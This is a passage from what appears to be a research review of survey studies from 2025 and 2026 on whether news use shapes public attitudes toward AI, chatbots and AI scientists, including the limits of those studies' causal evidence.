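A stricter approach is to ask whether a person's opinion changes after their news use changes. This removes the effect of permanent differences between people. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026), a three-wave survey of 8,806 people in six European countries, found that people with consistently higher political trust, especially in the European Union, had more positive attitudes to AI. If such people also prefer certain newspapers, those newspapers will seem to produce favorable opinions. The stricter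 approach is difficult to use because news habits are so stable that few people show the changes it needs.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

No other published study appears to have combined coded news coverage of chatbots with data on individual respondents' news use. Several newer surveys include part of this evidence.

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked a panel of US adults about their news habits in March 2023 and about AI scientists in February 2024 and February 2025. News habits and political ideology together explained 16.5 percent of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2024 and 6.7 percent in 2025. For scientists in general, the figures were 35 and 38 percent. The news data were equally old for both subjects, so their age is unlikely to be the main reason the link weakened for AI. People who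 disagreed about AI apparently differed less in their choice of news than people who disagreed about science.

Respondents rated AI scientists especially poorly on avoiding unintended consequences. Overall views did not improve between 2024 and 2025, which Walter and colleagues took as a sign of something more lasting than a moral panic. They left open whether news coverage contributed to these views. Their study did not code the coverage or account for people's earlier views of AI, so it is a weaker test of news effects than the Dutch study.

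Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and about 1,500 in the summer of 2023. The Dutch survey first asked about ChatGPT two months after its release, so it would have missed any earlier change of opinion. In Switzerland, the share who found it "not acceptable at all" to use AI in various decisions rose from 23 to 30 percent, and AI's share of the news tripled over the boom. But the researchers did not connect this rise in opposition to individual news use, and the spread of ChatGPT itself could explain it just as well.

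Some summaries of this research overstate the evidence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, says that media exposure and framing "play a critical role" in shaping views of generative AI. One study it cites found that people who consumed technology news or science fiction were more supportive of AI-generated art and also more concerned about its effect on society. If both are true of the same people, a single score for positive or negative opinion would miss much of what changed.

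*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how exposure to news and entertainment relates to people's estimates of AI's development, a measure closer to perceived capability. Reverse causation is a concern here too, because people who expect rapid progress have more reason to follow news about it.
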